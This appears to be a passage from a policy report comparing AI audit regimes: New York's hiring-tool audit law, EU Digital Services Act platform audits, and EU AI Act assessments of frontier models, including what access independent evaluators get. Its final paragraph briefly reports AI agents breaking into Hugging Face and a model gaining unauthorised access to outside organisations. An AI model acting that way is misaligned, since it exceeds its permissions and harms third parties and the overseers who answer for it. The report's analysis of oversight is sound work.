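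The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool for a decision. Employers have to post only the most recent audit, and unlike the rules for financial audits, the city's rules set no retention period for the auditor's work papers. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared while the researchers were still checking their data, so they had to drop it from the study. An applicant who suspects discrimination two years after being rejected may find that the audit in force when she applied is no longer available.

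Employers do not have to file their audits with the city, and DCWP keeps no public register of them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, on their website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available. The rules do not require employers to offer an alternative, though law firms and researchers sometimes describe this provision as a right to opt out.

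### "Null Compliance"

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of large internship providers and companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

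The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students had found, and the consumer group Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

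The study found 18 employers that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices; only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use a hiring tool, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or be hiding it. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, because it depends on how recruiters use the tool inside the company. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Financial regulators do not face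 this problem, because every public company must file audited accounts, so a missing report is itself a violation.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, though this was an impression from experience, not a measurement. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a poor ratio because it can serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

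One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the study began. It did not answer the researchers' questions and may have stopped using the tool. Another employer told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behavior, but nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the tool discriminate less.

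### What the auditors reported

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The sample also does not include the big management consultancies, because they were not doing these audits at the time.

The interviewees said they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. They also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors play, each with its own services. Because the law requires only a report, auditors who want to reduce discrimination have to sell their clients additional services, such as advice on governance or model design. This brings back the conflict between auditing and consulting that Congress tried to remove from accounting. The city's rules bar anyone involved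 in developing a tool from auditing it, but they do not define how much design advice counts as involvement.

The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that worked on the project, said it could identify only around 20 employers in the city with a completed and published audit. The interviews took place in the first six months of enforcement, when some problems might have been temporary, but a state audit of the city's enforcement two years later found many of the same problems.

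### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and according to Hoodline (2026) it received only two about hiring tools in the period. That may be partly because other complaints never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never got through to DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer she was accusing. Even a perfect helpline would have solved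 only part of the problem, since applicants rarely know that a tool assessed them or whether the law covers it.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to give technical help.

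The Comptroller did not prove the 17 potential violations. But the result is more worrying because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. These employers had at least tried to comply, so the review could not show how many others had ignored the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, technical help with reviews, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller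 had found.

DCWP's reply does not resolve the main weakness, which is that the agency waits for complaints and does not ask why it receives so few. It therefore has little basis for saying that violations are rare. Wright and colleagues had blamed the law, which they read as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded instead that the law allows such investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them.

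### Enforcement in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's report, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP's new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy around the start of October that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

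New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), now Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Hoodline reported another council proposal in May, prompted by the Comptroller's findings.

More staff would help DCWP review the audits that employers publish. To find violations among employers that publish nothing, it would have to investigate without waiting for a complaint, and in 2025 it declined to commit to doing so. Levine can subpoena internal records, which could show how much weight an employer really gives a tool's score.

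## Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022), or DSA, places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services use algorithms to decide which posts, videos, products and advertisements each person sees, and to find illegal content. Every year an outside auditor must examine whether the service, including these algorithms, complies with the Act. The audits therefore count as AI audits, though they also cover complaint forms and terms of service. They have recently come closer to covering frontier models, because the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

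Because the Commission designates each service and publishes the list, outsiders can see whose audit is missing, which they cannot do in New York.

### Who may audit a platform

Article 37 requires each service to undergo an audit at least once a year at its own expense. The service chooses the auditor, which must not have sold it non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. No firm may carry out these audits for the same service for more than ten consecutive years, while American companies face no limit on how long they keep a financial auditor.

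The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives examples of non-audit services, including training, software maintenance, content moderation and advice on internal controls. A one-off test of a moderation system also counts if the platform ordered it for internal purposes. A firm that audits the platform's financial accounts remains eligible.

Auditors must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence to examine the service. They do not need a licence or have to pass an examination, and can show their expertise through practical experience, scientific publications or earlier audits. Several organisations can share the work. Each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly, so an accounting firm could bring in a university laboratory to test the algorithms.

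The platform itself checks whether the auditor meets these conditions. The European technology think tank interface objected that the draft rules left unclear how a platform should judge an auditor's independence. A year later, the next auditor also assesses whether the previous audit followed the rules, but this may be the same firm, which then only has to explain how it stayed objective. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by December 2025 had kept their auditor.

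### Access and testing

Auditors under the Digital Services Act have rights to information and access that New York's auditors lack. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, explain its algorithms and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. During the audit, it must give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. The duty extends to relevant subcontractors.

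The platform may not hamper the audit or influence the auditor's methods, samples or conclusions, whether through contract terms, guidance or incentives. The platform and the auditor must attach their contract to the audit report, so readers can check it for agreed limits on the audit.

For every duty, the auditor must test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance, such as system logs. The auditor must test the algorithms only if she has "reasonable doubts" or considers such tests necessary, so an auditor without doubts can do much less testing. For these tests, the Delegated Regulation suggests simulated environments, adversarial testing and automated collection of data from the live service. For chat functions built on large language models, it advises assessing the platform's controls first and then choosing tests according to how robust those controls are.

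### Three kinds of opinion

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, with a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. The conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that missed one deadline can get the same opinion as one that neglected most of its duties. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore far more informative.

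An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why in the report. Unlike the rules for company accounts, the DSA sets no penalty for an inconclusive audit, and the platform can publish the report as it stands.

If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures with a timetable. The platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

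### Publication, redaction and records

The platform sends both reports to the Commission and to the regulator in its home member state without undue delay. It must publish them, along with its own risk assessment, within three months of receiving the audit report. The first 19 services published theirs in late November and early December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*.

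The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as passages that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each removal, so they can see if a platform has removed an unwelcome finding. Some removals limit what outsiders can learn about the auditor. The template asks for the name and qualifications of every member of the audit team, but the public version of the audit of X by FTI Consulting (2024) leaves out the names.

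Platforms must keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years, and the auditor checks that they do. FTI could not conclude whether X had met this duty because it could not verify that the company had kept the documents or ever produced them. Like New York's rules, the regulation sets no retention period for the auditor's own work papers. But it requires the auditor to attach its risk analysis and any test results to the report, so regulators receive part of the evidence with it.

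### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that every report in that round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Twenty-three services published audits in the second round. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not done so by December 2025, but the Commission had designated them only in mid-2024, so they may still have had time under the timetable for new services.

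KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports, some of which came from KPMG itself. Overall, 19 services received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments, while two received none. The results for individual duties varied much more:

| Duty, 2025 round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
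|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Disclose the main parameters of recommender systems | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

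Systemic risks are large-scale harms that a service may cause or worsen, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Auditors seldom gave a negative conclusion on these risks, but fewer than a third of services received a clean positive one for assessing or reducing them. Auditors found most fault with late or incomplete notifications, where they can compare the dates in a log with the platform's deadline. They have no comparable standard for judging whether a platform has met its duty to reduce systemic risks.

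KPMG found that negative conclusions fell from 11% of the total in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%, which it calls steady improvement. These percentages don't show how far the platforms themselves improved, because they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion and because X had meanwhile replaced its most critical auditor.

Results varied widely between services. The pornography site Stripchat received only positive conclusions. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, at 23%. Of its other conclusions that year, 42% of the total were positive with comments and 35% were positive. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article.

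Auditors reached no conclusion on between 17% and 20% of duties at each of Zalando, Facebook and Instagram, the highest shares. Zalando's auditor did not have enough evidence, while the main reason at Facebook and Instagram was that the Commission was already investigating.

### Declining to judge what the Commission is investigating

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes EY's explanation that it lacked a sufficient basis for an opinion because the Commission's investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, had recommended giving no conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the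 Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for matters under investigation. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully with the audit. The Delegated Regulation lists outside signs of risk among the grounds for reasonable doubt. Holznagel counts an investigation as one of those signs, so on his reading it should lead to more testing.

An auditor who knows that someone else may hold decisive evidence has reason to be less confident, but she can still carry out the tests, report what she found and leave only the conclusion open. If she skips the work altogether, the public gets the least information about the platforms and duties that most concern the regulator. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed this practice as of December 2025.

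FTI, which is not a member of the group, did not follow this approach when it audited X in 2024. It gave negative conclusions on X's assessment and reduction of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating both. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, advertising and moderation affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never gave FTI that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but limiting their reach. It treated this policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

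X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on the matters under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty but still issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. This appears to conflict with the Delegated Regulation, which bases a negative opinion on at least one negative conclusion. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and issued no overall opinion.

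X was free to change auditors, and changing them regularly can protect their independence. But the DSA, unlike the US rules for financial audits, does not require a company to disclose its disagreements with a departing auditor.

### Whose benchmarks?

The Act leaves many of its terms undefined. For example, it requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, without defining how often that is. In its published audit report, Facebook defined it as seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Facebook also defined acting "without undue delay" on certain complaints as acting within 72 hours.

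EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not provide legal interpretations, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in which EY questioned one of Meta's definitions. The auditor then measures the platform against the platform's own reading of the law. The Commission partly encouraged this by writing that auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks they receive from the platform. Holznagel argues that this guidance can apply only to metrics, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether the platform complied with the Act.

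If each auditor invents its own standard, two similar platforms may receive opposite opinions for the same conduct. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective reading of the articles on that subject, and sees a need for more guidance. Holznagel accepts that interpretation would make audits more subjective, but he considers competing readings useful while the law is new. An auditor can set a criterion openly, as FTI did when it ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms of service were clear and disclosed the benchmark.

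### How far auditors examined the algorithms

No service received a negative conclusion on its recommender systems in 2025, compared with between 13% and 25% of services a year earlier, depending on the provision. These provisions mainly concern disclosure and choice. For example, EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched the public description, but an accurately described system can still recommend harmful videos.

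The duties on systemic risk are supposed to cover that danger. But in its YouTube report EY declined to give "an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel objects that these possible faults are reasons to investigate. EY's wording goes much further than refusing to guarantee how a constantly changing system will behave next month, which would be reasonable. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports.

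He also found little sign that auditors had tried out the services in any depth. Facebook and Instagram must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that this option did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem, though anyone with a test account could have noticed it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* likewise found that the first assessments and audits paid too little attention to platform design and gave few specifics about their data, metrics and methods.

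Albert attributes much of this caution to the accounting firms, which brought habits from financial auditing and mostly checked whether the right procedures and documents existed. FTI's audit of X suggests that a firm from outside that group may be more critical, but this is only one case, and X may simply have complied less than the other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges. Albert adds that even FTI's criticisms were largely about procedure.

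The Commission's regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and to compare the risks before and after the platform introduced them. The regulation also describes audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators, and the Commission has continued its own investigations. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had inadequately assessed and reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. In the first audit, in 2024, EY had reached no conclusion on either Meta's duty to assess risks or its duty to reduce them, so the audit gave the public no independent view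 of the problem.

### The 2026 round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December, when it was still incomplete. Most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission had published in July 2025, which gives auditors a standard that the platforms did not write. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

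The companies now discuss generative AI throughout their risk assessments. Google added the risks of people using AI while thinking about suicide and of users forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual deepfakes cheaper to produce but mostly discussed deepfakes made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating images generated by X's own chatbot, Grok.

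OpenAI should receive the first audit report on ChatGPT by about December 2027 and publish it within three months. For a newly designated service, the audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish. The audit will test ChatGPT against the DSA's duties, while the EU AI Act has its own rules for the underlying models. If the auditor adopts EY's wording on algorithms, the report will offer no assurance about how the chatbot itself works.

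## Outside assessors under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a state-approved assessor called a notified body may have to certify certain high-risk systems, such as face-recognition software, before a company can sell them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models need no such certificate. Those that follow the Act's voluntary code of practice have independent evaluators test their models, but still decide for themselves whether to release them.

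### How an assessor becomes a notified body

The EU has long relied on notified bodies to check products such as lifts and medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, sets out how the system works for AI. Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which examines applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. A newly designated body can start work if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within two weeks, or within two months if the body has no accreditation certificate. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, a power that nobody has over auditors under New York's hiring law or the DSA.

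Each assessor is designated only for particular kinds of AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of codes for product types, biometric functions and underlying technologies. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents fall under another for emerging technologies. An assessor must state in its application which codes it wants the designation to cover.

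A notified body must be independent of the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name), of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors must not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The body must employ enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but must have enough in-house expertise to judge the results. It must carry liability insurance unless the member state accepts the liability.

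The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it, so the "client pays" problem remains. The Omnibus removes part of this problem for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly but can no longer choose a lenient one, and the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. This resembles the Gujarat scheme, in which plants had to accept the auditor they were given. The change will probably affect few systems, mostly biometric ones, because most other high-risk uses need no outside assessment.

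### Which systems need outside assessment

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the EU's official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
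| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

Most providers of high-risk systems can therefore assess themselves, by checking their own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and then signing a declaration of conformity. A hiring tool that needs an outside audit in New York can enter the EU market after its provider's own assessment. However, the EU's criteria are much broader than New York's impact ratios and include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

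A provider may also decide that a system in one of the listed categories poses no significant risk. It must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In New York, an employer that considers its tool exempt does not have to disclose that decision to anyone.

Biometric providers can avoid a notified body only by following official EU standards, or specifications the Commission has adopted in place of standards. Until these exist, they need outside assessment. If the law on a regulated product lets its maker assess it after following official standards, the maker may still do so, provided it has also followed standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Omnibus makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the maker to hire a notified body.

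### Access to data and to the model

A notified body starts with the technical documentation, which describes how the provider designed, trained and tested the system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for the assessment, and may examine them remotely. It can require further evidence or tests from the provider. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

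The body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to judge whether the system complies, has tried every other reasonable means without success, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. A reluctant provider could delay access by disputing whether the body has exhausted the alternatives. But it can't sell the system without a certificate, so delay hurts the provider more than the body. Platforms have less to lose under the DSA, because they can publish an inconclusive audit and keep operating.

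Access may be harder to arrange when the provider has built its product on another company's model and does not hold the training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may run more tests. The provider needs the body's approval for changes that could affect compliance.

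### Certificates and retention periods

Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can renew them after a new assessment. The body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

The provider must keep the technical documentation, quality management records and the notified body's decisions, including certificates, for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A notified body must keep records of its subcontractors' qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends. The Act sets no general retention period for the notified body's own work papers, and New York's rules and the DSA don't set one for auditors' work papers either.

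The public can see a copy of the certificate for most biometric systems in the EU database, but not the assessment behind it. Systems for policing and border control go into a closed section of the database.

### The delay and the shortage of notified bodies

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market on the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company can keep selling new units of the same model without a certificate. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

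Few notified bodies exist so far. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, reported that member states had designated "only a small number" as of early 2026 and that several had not yet set up a notifying authority. Medtech Insight also blamed slow member states in *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a single point of contact for AI supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

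For regulated products, the Omnibus lets existing notified bodies also assess the AI if their current approval covered the Act's main conditions on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Makers of medical devices can therefore use assessors they already know. Biometric systems have no older product law of this kind, so their providers depend on newly designated bodies.

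### When the Code of Practice requires an outside evaluator

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most US laws. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to hire outside assessors.

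That requirement comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. According to interface, mandatory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting, and industry representatives opposed it. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, but signatories can use it to show how they meet their duties. Other developers must show this in another adequate way.

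Under the Code, developers must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and repeat it after major changes. The assessment must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Independent external evaluators must test the model alongside the developer's own team, with two exceptions.

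A developer does not need outside assessors if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must create no materially different way for the harm to occur, and must score no higher on short benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. OpenAI's o3 tied with o1 on the simpler virology test, but that alone would not have exempted o3, because o3 was clearly more capable in general. Flagship models will therefore rarely qualify. The rule is weaker on the choice of reference model, because any model released before the Code can serve as one if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, even if no outsider ever tested it.

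The other exception applies when a developer cannot appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code calls for outside tests but not an outside audit. At least once a year, the developer assesses whether it has followed its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. These correspond to a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. The developer may do both itself, and needs external assurance only "as appropriate".

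### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being assessed and experience in testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The Code suggests qualifications for evaluation teams in general, such as a relevant PhD, an established evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in the field.

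"Independent external" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that the developer does not control its conclusions. The Code does not specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. No authority licenses these evaluators. The developer selects them and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Notified bodies face much stricter checks before they may assess systems such as emotion-recognition cameras.

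### Access, information and time

The developer must give outside evaluators enough access to carry out the tests. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, the scores it assigns to possible next words and its written reasoning. It also includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should receive relevant information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), training data and earlier test results.

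Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators also need enough computing power and engineering support to find faults that would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, since it could otherwise use them to train the model for the test.

After release, the developer should give another group of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with fewer safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who meet certain conditions, such as those on user data and public safety. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators can do some of the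 same work as uninvited researchers, but with better access and less fear of a lawsuit.

### Records and publication

Developers should give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, and describes the access they had. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify that decision. Developers must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

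The Code requires developers to keep detailed documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Developers must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management. A compliance auditor would especially need these records, but the Code does not clearly apply the ten-year period to them. The Code sets no retention period for the outside evaluators' own records.

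Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer removes anything that would weaken the developer's security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require the summary to include the outside evaluators' conclusions.

### How much access is "adequate"?

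*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Two developers could both claim to comply while one lets evaluators examine the model's internals and the other only lets them send it questions. The paper also reports that outside evaluators still typically get days with a model instead of weeks.

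The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as best at the time, so if they all gave evaluators little access, they could defend that as best practice.

The Code can also be read more strictly. It requires that evaluators have adequate access to run the tests it prescribes, and that those tests use state-of-the-art methods to bring out everything the model can do. On this reading, access too limited for those methods would be inadequate, even if it were common. But the developer first judges whether access is adequate, and only the AI Office can challenge that judgement with legal force.

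Defenders of the open wording reply that a fixed list would soon be out of date. The Code cites the rapid pace of AI development as a reason to interpret its terms by their purpose. The Act's compute threshold could become outdated in the same way. The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the term more concrete, and accept that the standard for each may change.

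The reply is a convincing objection to a permanent list of techniques, but a less convincing one to a minimum that regulators revise regularly. The Code already contains fixed numbers, such as 20 days for an evaluation and five samples from each test. Its lead drafters also recommended updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The AI Office could set minimum access in guidance and raise it as methods improve.

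### The Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may test a general-purpose model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It may also appoint outside experts to do the testing, who must have scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of every AI provider. The developer does not choose these experts, so they have less reason to avoid findings it would dislike.

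These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary.

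The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when this work began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

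So far, the Commission has announced only requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, to more than 30 recipients, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told AI providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

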